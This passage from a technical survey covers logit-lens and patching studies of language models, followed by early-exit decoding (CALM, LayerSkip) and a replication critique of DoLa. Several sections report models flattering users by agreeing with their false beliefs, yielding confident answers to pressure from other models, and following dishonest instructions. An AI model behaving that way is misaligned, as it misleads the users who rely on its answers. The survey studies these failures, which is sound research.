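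The study also compared the states using sparse autoencoders, which describe a state as a combination of a few active features from a large learned set. In Llama-3.1-8B, honest and neutral prompts produced nearly the same features throughout (cosine similarity above 0.95), while the dishonest prompt made the features diverge sharply between layers 10 and 16. That is slightly before layer 18, where Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found that the same model mostly chooses among answer options. The dishonest instruction may therefore affect the answer as it forms, rather than override a true answer already in place, but the study did not test this by intervention.

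### Agreement with a user's false belief

Models also tend to agree with users who are wrong, a behaviour known as sycophancy. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), seven models with about 7 billion parameters answered MMLU questions after the user said a wrong option was correct. On average, the models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time. The rate was similar whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert.

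Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the four options through Llama-3.1-8B. They converted the logit $l_x$ of each option into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{DS}(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\min}}{l_{\max} - l_{\min}} .$$

In the first ten layers, neither the right answer nor the user's answer stood out. Between layers 16 and 19, the right answer pulled ahead if the user had expressed no opinion; otherwise, the user's answer did. Despite the paper's title, the right answer never gained a strong lead when the user had expressed an opinion. Wang and colleagues conclude that the opinion prevents the factual preference from forming. The score is a poor measure of the size of a lead, though, because the leading option gets a 1 whether it leads by 0.01 or by 10.

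They also replaced the model's state after a sycophantic prompt with its state after a neutral one, which reduced agreement. But in Llama they did this at layer 32, the last layer, where the answer is already decided, so the swap cannot show where the opinion takes effect.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, made the same kind of replacement at every layer. They used science questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user suggested a wrong option. Under the logit lens, the probability of each of the four options stayed at about 25% until layer 16, after which the probability of the user's option rose sharply.

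A flat reading could mean only that the lens fails at those layers. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), another study of sycophancy, uses the tuned lens for this reason. Chen and colleagues checked their reading with a second type of prompt, which expressed no opinion and swapped the letters of the right option and a wrong one. When they inserted the state from the original question into this version, the model's answer changed only from layer 17 onwards. This result matches the lens reading of where the model retrieves its answer.

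Inserting the same state into the prompt with the user's opinion began to recover the right answer from around layer 12. The opinion is therefore present in the state about five layers before the model retrieves an answer, in a form that the lens does not show. Chen and colleagues traced this signal to a small set of early attention heads. Removing these heads eliminated most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on neutral prompts. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the signal was spread over more heads.

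The order is reversed in GPT-J with false examples, where the right answer appears first and the copying heads act afterwards. The form of the misleading information may explain the difference. To copy a label from a similar example, a model must first recognise which examples are similar, which takes several layers. It doesn't need to do this when a user names the option directly, as in "I believe the answer is B".

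If the user only asks "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, the model has no suggested option to copy. Chen and colleagues found that a different set of heads then suppresses the original answer and promotes another one. This is closer to overriding in the ordinary sense, though the correct answer comes from earlier in the conversation, not from an earlier layer.

### Pressure from other models

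In *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026), three other language models all argued for the same wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B gave up 76% of the answers it had been confident about when the arguments appeared in the user's message, and 98% when they appeared as its own earlier replies. Under the logit lens, the wrong answer became the leading answer at layer 17 in both cases, about where this model's answers first become readable.

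Replacing the state at layer 18 or later with one from an undisturbed run restored 96% of the lost probability, as expected, since the undisturbed state already contains the right answer by then. The restoration developed between layers 14 and 18 and depended on attention, while the MLP blocks contributed almost nothing.

Post-training cannot be the only cause of sycophancy, though many researchers blame it because people who rate answers tend to prefer agreement. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared base and instruction-tuned models from four families, and the base models were sycophantic at least as often in 10 of 12 comparisons. The overthinking that Halawi and colleagues found also occurred in both kinds of model.

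### Evidence that models register the error

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues that models detect a user's error but override that knowledge when they agree. In twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the attention heads that respond most strongly to false statements were largely the same as those that respond to a user's false belief. Switching off these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy in judging facts stayed at about 70%, so the heads apparently help this model resist a mistaken user. But switching them off in Qwen3-8B reduced agreement by 61 points, so they do not play the same role in every model.

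Pandey also used the logit lens to compare cases where a model agreed with a mistaken user to cases where it corrected the user. In Gemma-2-2B, the difference between the two groups peaked at layer 19 of 26, at more than twice its final value. The difference peaked at layer 30 of 32 in Mistral-7B and grew steadily up to the last layer in Llama-3.1-70B. Pandey interprets the peaks in the smaller models as a right answer that later layers override, and suggests the process is more spread out in the largest model.

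A difference between the two groups does not show which answer the model favoured in the cases where it went on to agree. The peak would also appear if the model leaned towards agreement at every layer in those cases and the logits were larger in the middle layers than at the end. Separate curves for the two groups would settle this. The results also may not apply to matters of opinion. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) finds that the representations of agreement on facts and agreement on opinions differ more in Llama-3.1-8B than in Gemma-3-12B.

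## Stopping early when an intermediate layer is confident

Early exit saves time by skipping the layers that a token doesn't need. After layer $\ell$, the model computes a confidence score $c_\ell$. If the score reaches a threshold $\lambda$, the model outputs that layer's top token and stops; otherwise it runs the next layer. In a model with $L$ layers,

$$\text{exit layer} = \min\{\ell : c_\ell \ge \lambda \ \text{ or } \ \ell = L\}.$$

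Early exit can skip many layers on an easy token and none on a hard one, whereas pruning removes the same layers for every token. "Early exit" can also mean cutting a model's written reasoning short once the model is confident in its answer, which reduces the number of tokens generated rather than the number of layers run for each token.

Early exit needs a readout that works at the exit layer. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Kaplan, 2026) tested readouts at layer 12 of a 24-layer Qwen2.5 model. It counted a token as acceptable if it was in the smallest set of tokens that held 90% of the full model's probability. The plain logit lens gave an acceptable token at most 1.4% of the time. A learned affine map, as in the tuned lens, did so 61–78% of the time, depending on the kind of text.

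### Four confidence scores

The simplest confidence score is the top token's probability. Another is the gap between the two highest probabilities. A third is the cosine similarity between the hidden states before and after a layer, which assumes that once the state stops changing, the predicted token will too. The fourth comes from a small classifier trained to estimate, from the hidden state alone, whether the layer's top token matches the final layer's.

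Suppose a six-layer model completes "Vienna lies on the" as follows.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top token | river | banks | banks | Danube | Danube | Danube |
| Top probability | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Second-highest probability | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Gap | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
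| Similarity to previous state | – | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the model stops at layer 3 and outputs "banks" if it uses the top probability, or stops at layer 5 and outputs "Danube" if it uses the gap. With the stability score and a threshold of 0.95, it stops at layer 4.

The gap can never be larger than the top probability, so at the same threshold, a model using the gap never exits earlier than one using the top probability. A comparison is fairer if the thresholds make the model exit equally often with each score. When Kaplan did this, the top probability, the gap and the entropy gave acceptable tokens at rates within about two percentage points of each other. The stability score picked tokens no better than chance. A linear classifier on the hidden state did better, with an AUROC of 0.59–0.75, but worse than the top probability, at 0.78–0.85.

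The better scores take more computation because they require multiplying by the whole unembedding matrix. By Kaplan's count, this takes as much computation as 9.2 ordinary layers in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.4 layers in one with 7 billion. Testing after every layer of a small model could therefore use more computation than it saves, and Kaplan tests at only one layer.

### CALM and its guarantee

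In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) developed CALM, the method that later work usually takes as its reference. They used T5, an older design in which an encoder reads the input and a separate decoder writes the output. They trained the eight-layer decoder to predict the next token from every layer, with more weight on the later ones.

An early mistake can do more damage than a late one because more text follows it. When the researchers replaced a single token of a summary with the full model's tenth choice, the result was worse the earlier they did it. CALM therefore lowers the threshold as the text gets longer:

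$$\lambda_t = 0.9\,\lambda + 0.1\, e^{-\tau t/N},$$

where $t$ is the token's position, $N$ the maximum length and $\tau$ sets how fast the threshold falls; the result is capped at 1. With $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\tau = 4$, it falls from 0.82 at the start to 0.72 at the end.

To choose $\lambda$, the user first sets a tolerance $\delta$ for how much the early-exit text may differ from the full model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. CALM then looks for a threshold that satisfies

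$$P\left( \mathbb{E}[\text{difference}] \le \delta \right) \ge 0.95 .$$

The procedure, called Learn then Test, needs $n$ sample prompts but no correct answers. It starts with a strict threshold and measures the average difference $\hat E$ between the two versions of each text. If the true average were above $\delta$, the chance of measuring one as low as $\hat E$ would be at most

$$p = e^{-2n(\delta - \hat E)^2} \qquad (\hat E < \delta).$$

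If $p$ is at most 0.05, the threshold passes and the procedure tries a slightly lower one. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. With 1,000 prompts and a tolerance of 0.10, a measured difference of 0.05 passes ($p \approx 0.007$), but 0.07 fails ($p \approx 0.17$) even though it is within the tolerance. In practice, Schuster and colleagues use a tighter bound, which allows measured differences closer to the tolerance to pass.

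The guarantee covers the average over prompts, so individual outputs can differ from the full model's by much more. It holds only if new prompts come from the same source as the sample. It limits only the difference from the full model's output, so it doesn't ensure that outputs are correct. A second version uses reference answers and limits how much worse the early-exit output may be than the full model's.

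The table shows how many of the eight decoder layers CALM used on average with a tolerance of 0.25.

| Score | News summaries | English–French translation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between top two | 2.62 | 1.76 | 1.03 |
| Trained classifier | 4.51 | 2.97 | 1.37 |
| Hidden-state stability | 7.97 | 2.84 | 2.00 |

Using the gap to decide when to stop made generation an estimated 1.9 to 2.8 times as fast. At a tolerance of 0.1, the speedup on summaries fell to 1.4 times. The stability score often did worse than using the same number of layers for every token, which agrees with Kaplan's result on a much newer model. On summaries, computing the gap roughly doubled the decoder's total arithmetic despite the skipped layers, though the model can run the next layer while it computes the gap.

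### Missing states for skipped layers

When a transformer generates a token, attention in each layer uses keys and values, which are vectors that the layer computed from the states of earlier tokens. If an earlier token exited after layer 3, layers 4 and above have no keys or values for it.

When a token exits early, CALM copies the hidden state from the exit layer to the skipped layers, and each skipped layer computes its own keys and values from the copy. To test this separately from the confidence score, Schuster and colleagues let the model exit at the first layer whose top token matched the final layer's, which requires knowing the final layer's top token in advance. The model used an average of 1.53 layers per token, and its summaries scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, compared with 38.32 for the full model. When they reused the exit layer's keys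 and values instead of recomputing them for each skipped layer, the score fell to 23.02.

Current language models such as Llama use a single stack of layers to process the input and generate the output. *River-LLM* (Shen and Zou, 2026) compared four remedies for missing states on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Computing the missing states when a later token needs them loses much of the time saved. Hiding the affected tokens from attention lowers accuracy, so the model has to exit later to compensate. A third remedy requires each token to exit no later than the one before, which avoids gaps but rules out many early exits, though it was still faster in practice than CALM's copying.

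Shen and Zou's own method sends the token through compressed copies of the remaining layers, with weights stored in 4 bits. The copies run about 2.4 times as fast as the originals and produce nearly the same keys and values. The method made generation 1.53 to 2.16 times as fast on maths and code. Each token still passes through every layer or its compressed copy, so the method doesn't strictly stop early. That may explain why it can use the stability score, which did badly elsewhere. Here the score only has to predict how well the compressed layers will imitate the originals, and it correlates moderately with that (0.55).

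Early exiting is also harder on servers that process many texts at once, because tokens in the same batch qualify to exit at different layers. Bae (2025), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms*, warns that choosing an exit layer separately for each token can reduce a server's total output.

### LayerSkip: drafting early and checking with the rest

Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *LayerSkip*, began by applying the logit lens to a Llama model with 7 billion parameters as it wrote a short program. The model needed 23.45 of its 32 layers per token on average, so even a perfect exit rule would have saved only about a quarter of the computation. The model needed all 32 layers to predict "for" at the start of a loop. For another token, it predicted "range" at layer 7, predicted something else between layers 22 and 26, and then returned to "range".

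They therefore trained models to rely less on late layers. They skipped each layer at random, with a probability that rises with depth. With a maximum rate of 10%, the first layer always runs, a middle layer is skipped about 4% of the time, and the last layer is skipped 10% of the time. The training loss also includes the predictions of intermediate layers, all decoded with the model's single unembedding matrix. Including every layer at every step slowed training and made the last layer's predictions worse, so they included only some layers at each step, in rotation.

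| Llama 2 7B | Layer 16, original | Layer 16, LayerSkip | Layer 32, original | Layer 32, LayerSkip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia | 1,900 | 8.12 | 4.32 | 4.30 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 38.9% | 40.2% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| TriviaQA (written answers) | 0.6% | 11.8% | 58.5% | 56.8% |

The middle layer becomes much better at predicting text but still answers few trivia questions correctly, so LayerSkip uses it only for drafts. The first layers write several tokens, and the remaining layers then check them all in a single pass, which is much faster than generating them one at a time. If the model drafts twelve tokens and the first eight match what the full model would have chosen, it keeps those eight, adds the full model's ninth and starts a new draft. The check also computes the keys and values for the layers that were skipped during drafting.

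LayerSkip drafts tokens from a fixed layer, so it needs no confidence score. A wrong draft wastes time but should not change the output. On news summaries, unchecked drafts from layer 8 scored 0.012 on ROUGE-2, another overlap measure, while the full model scored 0.079. When the full model checked the drafts, the score was 0.078 and generation was 1.86 times as fast. The model accepted 69% of the drafted tokens.

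LayerSkip training can make the full model less accurate. After 419 billion tokens of it, Llama 3 8B's accuracy at the last layer fell from 66.5% to 60.5% on MMLU and from 54.2% to 45.0% on GSM8K. Before this training, its middle layers were far worse predictors than Llama 2's. Elhoushi and colleagues suspect that Llama 3's longer pretraining is the reason, because in their own small models, ordinary training on more text improved the last layer's predictions but made the middle layer's worse.

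### Fewer exits in newer models

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, found the same trend across model generations. They let each model exit once its intermediate logits were similar enough to its final logits, which they had computed beforehand, and allowed accuracy to fall by up to 5 percentage points. On MMLU, Llama 2 7B skipped 4.7% of its layers, Llama 3 8B skipped 0.2% and Qwen3-8B skipped 0.1%. gpt-oss-20B skipped the most, at 7.3%. In their wider comparison, larger models generally had more potential for early exit, and post-training reduced it.

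These figures are not a strict upper limit, because Wei and colleagues decoded the intermediate states without any learned correction and required similar logits, when a matching top token would be enough. Shen and Zou calculated that, with trained exit layers, a small Llama 3.2 model could in theory run 3.3 times as fast on maths problems, with a 6% drop in accuracy. This assumes that the right exit for each token is known and that the exits add no computation. Newer models may therefore still have much of the answer in their middle layers, but in a form that the ordinary output step cannot use.

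### Confident and wrong at an early layer

Any exit rule based on confidence fails when an early layer assigns high confidence to the wrong answer. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (Bajpai and Hanawal, 2025) examines such cases in BERT-large, a 24-layer model from 2018, with a classifier attached to each layer. The task was to decide whether a sentence answers a question. At layer 4, the classifier gave the wrong class a probability above 0.7 on about 12% of the examples. A threshold of 0.7 would let all of them exit by layer 4.

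Confidence can also be misleading in newer designs. *SwiftKV* (2024) describes a language model with an added early exit. When the exit's top probability was above 0.95, its token matched the final layer's in somewhat more than 66% of cases. The exit was trained on only 160 million tokens, and longer training should help.

Bajpai and Hanawal's remedy multiplies the confidence by a learned reliability score $g$ between 0 and 1. If a layer gives its top class a probability of 0.9 but $g$ is only 0.6, the product is 0.54, and the example continues to the next layer. They train $g$ together with the exit classifiers, using the loss

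$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE} \cdot (1 + g) + \max(0,\, c - \phi)^2 .$$

Here $\mathrm{CE}$ is the classifier's ordinary loss, which is large when the classifier gives the true class a low probability. A high $g$ on such an example increases the total loss further, so training lowers $g$ there. The second term keeps $g$ from becoming zero everywhere by penalising the model if the share $\phi$ of examples with $g \ge 0.5$ falls below a target $c$.

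The method also adjusts the threshold during use. It treats ten possible thresholds as the arms of a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player learns by trial which of several slot machines pays best. The reward for each threshold is the product of confidence and reliability, minus a small penalty for every layer used.

On the sentence task, the method's accuracy was 92.4%, compared with 92.0% for the full model and 91.6% for CALM. Over six language tasks, it was on average 1.85 times as fast as the full model, and CALM was 1.39 times as fast. It also did better than CALM on unfamiliar input. When the researchers added heavy noise to pictures that a model had to describe, the method's captions scored 125.5 on a standard measure, compared with 128.6 for the full model and 110.3 for CALM. But the bandit learns without correct answers, so it can only be as good as $g$. If $g$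 is too high on a new kind of input, the bandit will learn to exit too early.

### How errors feed back during generation

When a language model generates a wrong token, that token becomes part of the input for later predictions, whereas a classifier's mistake affects only one example. Kaplan generated every token from layer 12 of a 24-layer model, with no way to fall back on later layers. The resulting text had a perplexity of 178 under the full model, compared with 1.70 for the full model's own text. The early-exit text stayed coherent for a median of about eight tokens.

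About 70% of the tokens at this layer are acceptable when the full model wrote the preceding text. When the layer generates the text itself, each bad token becomes part of the context for the next one. The readout was trained on text from the full model, so it is less reliable when the context contains errors, and early errors can lead to more.

To check this explanation, Kaplan refitted the readout on 2,494 positions from the degenerate text, using the full model's choices as targets. Perplexity fell to 16.0, which supports the explanation, but the text still lost coherence after about nine tokens. Unfamiliar text is therefore only part of the problem. Another part may be the approximated keys and values of the skipped layers, since every later token depends on them.

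Falling back on the full model helps most when the fallback is based on the intermediate layer's confidence. At half the full model's compute, running all layers on a fixed schedule gave a perplexity of 14.4, while running them only when confidence fell below a threshold gave 3.2.

Fluent text can still hide serious errors. Kaplan gave three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters 60 arithmetic word problems, all of which they solved when run in full. With an exit at half depth and a threshold of 0.7, they solved 10, 12 and 28. With a threshold of 0.85, they solved 11, 34 and 40. Yet the 7-billion-parameter model, which solved only 12 at the lower threshold, had a higher rate of acceptable tokens on arithmetic than on any of the six other kinds of text tested. A solution runs to about 200 tokens, of which perhaps five carry the answer, so a wrong number barely changes an average over all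 tokens. In one case the model explained how to work out a car's mileage but gave the distance as 1,000 miles, when the problem said 75.

The safe threshold also depends on the text. The 1.5-billion-parameter model needed a threshold of 0.30 on arithmetic and 0.98 on explanations in Chinese for 90% of the tokens produced by stopping early to be acceptable. The arithmetic failures mean that even a threshold calibrated this way may be far too low for the task.

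### Limiting the harm from misleading context

Early exit can also improve answers when false examples in a prompt cause overthinking. In *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, the model exits at the first layer in its second half whose top probability passes the threshold. If no layer passes, the model answers the question without the context, using all its layers. In that case, CALM would use the full model's answer to the original prompt, which the misleading context has influenced.

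The threshold again comes from Learn then Test, but with a different measure of harm:

$$\ell = \text{error with context and early exit} \;-\; \text{error of the full model without context}.$$

For a single classification, $\ell$ is 1 if the context made a right answer wrong, −1 if it made a wrong answer right, and 0 otherwise. Learn then Test needs values between 0 and 1. CALM does this by counting negative values as zero, which would discard all the benefit of helpful contexts. The new method instead rescales $\ell$ to $(\ell+1)/2$ and adjusts the tolerance the same way.

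The researchers tested four Llama models, two of them trained with LayerSkip, on eight classification tasks where half the prompts had correct examples and half had false ones. The models had memorised some of the datasets, so the researchers used arbitrary words such as "river" and "stone" as labels and stated in the prompt which word stood for which class. In a ninth task, the models answered questions about a passage that sometimes suggested a wrong answer and did not contain the right one. Average harm stayed within the tolerance throughout. At a tolerance of 0.05, the models used 53% fewer layers on the classification tasks than with CALM's treatment of negative values.

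The model fell back to answering without the passage for 3.0% of misleading passages and 0.9% of helpful ones. When it did so on a misleading passage, the answer without context was better than the early-exit answer 71% of the time. This is only a rough measure of quality, because the dataset doesn't include correct answers for these questions and the researchers used ones generated by GPT-5.

The guarantee covers average harm across helpful and misleading contexts, so gains on one can offset losses on the other. Suppose good examples raise accuracy by 20 points on half the prompts and false ones lower it by 20 points on the rest. The average harm is zero, which satisfies any tolerance, even though the false examples do as much damage as before. Counting negative harm as zero would raise the average to at least 0.10 and rule out this threshold at a tolerance of 0.05. Some of the saving in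 layers therefore comes from a weaker requirement. The paper recommends the stricter version where protection matters more than speed, but in its tests, harm on the prompts with false examples sometimes exceeded the tolerance even under that version.

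## Decoding by contrasting layers: DoLa and its replication

DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers) runs every layer and compares the final layer's prediction with an earlier layer's. Among the plausible next tokens, it favours the one whose probability has grown by the largest factor since the earlier layer. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) proposed DoLa as a way to make models state fewer falsehoods without further training or looking anything up. They adapted contrastive decoding, an older method that compares a large model's probabilities with those of a smaller, weaker model. DoLa replaces the weaker model with an early layer of the large one.

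### Names and dates that change late

The idea came from logit-lens readings of LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers. Chuang and colleagues asked the model who was the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize, and in which year. As it wrote its answer, they measured how far each layer's next-token distribution was from the final layer's. For "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", the distance was still large in the highest layers. For function words such as "was" and "the", and for words copied from the question, it was small from the middle layers onwards. They concluded that the last layers might still be adding factual knowledge.

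They checked the pattern on about 3,250 examples from a dataset that marks names. For each token, they looked for the layer whose distribution was farthest from the final one, considering only even-numbered layers and counting the word embedding as layer 0. This was layer 0 in 76% of cases for ordinary words and 36% for names. For names, it was layer 22 or later in 58% of cases.

So LLaMA-7B does revise its predictions in its last layers when a name comes next. But the test did not measure whether the revised predictions were more accurate. A model that replaces one wrong name with another would produce the same numbers.

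### How DoLa chooses a token

DoLa begins with a set $\mathcal{C}$ of candidate early layers. Chuang and colleagues divided each model into two to four blocks of layers, used a validation set to choose one block for each task, and kept only its even-numbered layers as candidates. For LLaMA-7B, the two blocks were the lower and upper halves of the network.

At each token, DoLa then selects the candidate layer $s$ whose distribution differs most from the final one. It measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Luo and colleagues used to compare base and post-trained models:

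$$s = \arg\max_{\ell \in \mathcal{C}} D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p_L, p_\ell).$$

In the example about Australia's capital, the divergence from the final layer, calculated with base-2 logarithms, is 0.39 for the early layer and 0.16 for the middle one, so DoLa would select the early layer. The reasoning is that if the prediction changes greatly after a layer, the later layers have probably added a lot of knowledge. But the divergence is also close to its maximum of 1 when the early distribution is flat over the whole vocabulary and the final one is concentrated on a few tokens, so DoLa can select a layer that makes no definite prediction.

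Next, DoLa divides each token's final probability by its early probability. It does this only for the set $V$ of tokens that the final layer considers plausible, and gives all others a probability of zero:

$$V = \{x : p_L(x) \ge \alpha \max_w p_L(w)\}, \qquad \hat p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\ln \frac{p_L(x)}{p_s(x)}\right) = \frac{p_L(x)/p_s(x)}{\sum_{y \in V} p_L(y)/p_s(y)} .$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the value Chuang and colleagues give, a token must have at least a tenth of the top token's probability.

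Suppose a model has to name the capital of the US state of Washington, which is Olympia.

| | Seattle | Olympia | Spokane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early probability | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
| Final probability | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Ratio | 1 | 4 | 300 |
| At or above the cutoff of 0.05 | yes | yes | no |
| DoLa's probability | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |

The ordinary model would answer "Seattle". Its probability is high from the start, presumably because a well-known city in the state is an obvious guess, but the later layers don't raise it. Olympia's probability quadruples, so DoLa chooses Olympia. Without the cutoff, Spokane would get a probability of 0.98 because its early probability was close to zero, even though its probability at the final layer is still low.

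The cutoff also preserves easy predictions. If a token's probability rises from 0.95 to 0.99, its ratio is barely above 1, but no other token can reach the cutoff of 0.099, so DoLa still chooses it.

If only the early probabilities of Seattle and Olympia changed, to 0.010 and 0.008, both would grow by a factor of 50 by the final layer. DoLa would then give each a probability of 0.50, removing the final layer's slight preference for Seattle without favoring Olympia.

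Models using DoLa tended to repeat earlier sentences in longer texts, especially in step-by-step reasoning. Chuang and colleagues therefore added a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. The penalty improved DoLa's results on two reasoning tests but worsened those of the ordinary model.

### The original results

The main benchmark was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on which misconceptions are common, such as how long to wait before reporting a missing person. Its multiple-choice version has three scores. MC1 is the share of questions on which the single best answer gets the highest score. MC2 is the share of the total probability given to true answers when several are true. MC3 measures how well the true answers rank above the false ones. When the model wrote its own answers, a fine-tuned GPT-3 judged whether each one was truthful and informative.

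In FACTOR, the model must pick the factually correct continuation of a passage from four options. StrategyQA tests reasoning with questions that need several facts, and GSM8K tests it with maths problems. The table shows scores in per cent, without and with DoLa.

| | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-33B | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 25.6 → 32.2 | 28.3 → 28.9 | 31.7 → 30.5 | 30.8 → 31.1 |
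| TruthfulQA, MC2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 46.9 → 64.6 |
| TruthfulQA, written (truthful and informative) | 26.9 → 40.8 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 34.8 → 49.2 |
| FACTOR, news | 58.3 → 62.0 | 61.1 → 62.5 | 63.8 → 65.4 | 63.6 → 66.2 |
| FACTOR, Wikipedia | 58.6 → 62.2 | 62.6 → 66.2 | 69.5 → 70.3 | 72.2 → 72.4 |
| StrategyQA | 60.1 → 64.1 | 66.6 → 67.6 | 69.9 → 72.1 | 70.5 → 72.9 |
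| GSM8K | 10.8 → 10.5 | 16.7 → 18.0 | 33.8 → 35.5 | 51.2 → 54.0 |

DoLa did this while slowing generation by only 1–8%. Gains on FACTOR and the reasoning tests are small but fairly consistent. Gains on MC2 are very large, at 13 to 23 points, but MC1 hardly changed in the three bigger models. It would be odd for a method to shift so much probability to true answers without making the best one rank first more often.

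Some of the improvement in written answers comes from the model answering more questions. LLaMA-33B's truthfulness score fell with DoLa, from 62.5% to 56.4%, but the model replied "I have no comment" to only 8% of the questions, down from 38%. That reply counts as truthful but not informative, so the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness rose.

The paper's control experiments give mixed support for choosing the early layer separately for each token. Using a fixed layer, selected on validation data, worked slightly better than DoLa in most comparisons on TruthfulQA and FACTOR, but usually worse on the reasoning tests. Contrasting only with layer 0 raised LLaMA-7B's MC2 score to 61.7%, nearly as high as the full method did. Layer 0 is the embedding of the current token, before any attention to the question, so it can hardly contain a plausible but false answer for the later layers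 to correct.

Chuang and colleagues also tested two models outside the Llama family. DoLa improved MPT-7B's results on most tasks but worsened GPT-2 Medium's. On FACTOR's news passages, GPT-2 Medium's accuracy fell from 41.0% to 22.2%, below the 25% expected by chance. They suggest that small models store too little knowledge for their layers to differ much.

### Scores without a softmax

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the multiple-choice tests on ten models from seven families, ranging from 7 to 72 billion parameters. It also found a problem with how the original study calculated its TruthfulQA scores.

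To score an answer of several tokens, researchers normally add up the tokens' log-probabilities. These are never positive, so each additional token lowers the score or leaves it unchanged. Chuang and colleagues instead added up the raw log-ratios $\ln (p_L/p_s)$, without the softmax that would turn them into log-probabilities. These log-ratios are mostly positive, because the tokens of a sensible answer usually gain probability between an early layer and the last. Additional tokens therefore tend to raise the score, which favours long answers.

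For example, suppose a false answer has five tokens, a true one has ten, and every token has a log-probability of −1. The false answer has the higher total score, −5 compared with −10. If we add 3 to the score of every token, the true answer has the higher total, 20 compared with 10, although the model's knowledge hasn't changed.

A flat early layer has this effect. If it assigns every token in a vocabulary of size $N$ the probability $p_s = 1/N$, the log-ratio is $\ln p_L + \ln N$. LLaMA-7B's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so the $\ln N$ term would add 10.4 to an answer's score for each token. This may be why contrasting with layer 0 worked nearly as well as the full method.

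Da Silva and colleagues tested the length bias without using any early layer. They shifted the ordinary model's final logits so that the smallest was zero, added 20 to each, and used the results as scores without a softmax. The table shows MC2 for eight of the ten models.

| | Ordinary model | DoLa with softmax | DoLa without softmax | Ordinary logits plus 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 40.6% | 52.0% | 61.8% | 61.5% |
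| Llama 2 7B | 43.4% | 43.9% | 62.4% | 61.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.8% | 48.8% | 63.4% | 64.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 48.2% | 62.8% | 64.3% |
| OLMo 7B | 39.6% | 39.5% | 61.2% | 51.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 37.2% | 52.5% | 59.7% | 58.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.4% | 53.7% | 47.5% | 61.8% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 62.6% | 46.0% | 57.0% | 68.0% |

Without the softmax, most of the smaller models seem to gain 15 to 20 points or more, and adding a constant does about as well. With the softmax, LLaMA-7B and Pythia still improve substantially, but the others gain little or nothing. LLaMA-7B's MC2 falls from 63.8% to 52.0%, against a baseline of 40.6%, so it loses about half of the originally reported gain.

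Chuang and colleagues disclosed this choice in an appendix. They wrote that leaving out the softmax gave better results on this one test, and they reported an MC2 of 52.2% with the softmax, almost identical to the replication's result. They treated the difference as an improvement in performance and did not consider answer length.

The original paper gives a cutoff of 0.1, but Da Silva and colleagues obtained only 44.1% for LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA with that value. With no cutoff, they obtained 52.0%, which is close to the original result of 52.2%, so the original run may also have had no cutoff.

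### Results in the other models

Da Silva and colleagues' test favoured DoLa, because for each model they tried four blocks of layers, then six values of the cutoff, and reported the combination with the highest MC1. Even so, MC1 rounded to the nearest point was the same or lower with DoLa in seven or eight of the ten models. The count varies because the paper's tables give different baselines for Qwen 2 7B.

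Qwen 2 72B had the largest loss, with MC2 falling from 63% to 46%. Most of this drop was avoidable. The researchers selected settings by MC1, which gave Qwen a strict cutoff of 0.5. At a cutoff of 0.1, MC2 was 60%, only 3 points below the baseline.

On FACTOR's news passages, LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 58% to 63%, replicating the original gain. Among the other nine models, only Pythia's accuracy changed by more than one point, falling from 51% to 48%, although Pythia had gained on another test of factuality.

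The cutoff may explain part of LLaMA-7B's gain on FACTOR. Accuracy rose from a baseline of 58.5% to only 58.8% with no cutoff, but to 62.5% with a cutoff of 0.1. When scoring fixed answers, the original method gives every token below the cutoff a score of −1,000, so a single implausible token can rule out an option. Applying the cutoff without the contrast would show how much of the gain comes from the early layer.

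### Right and wrong answers that rise together

To explain the failures, Da Silva and colleagues used the logit lens to track the probabilities of right and wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions across layers. In most models, both were very low in the early layers and then rose sharply at the same layer. DoLa depends on the wrong answer becoming likely before the right one, as Seattle does in the first example. If both start near zero and rise together, the early layer provides no useful comparison.

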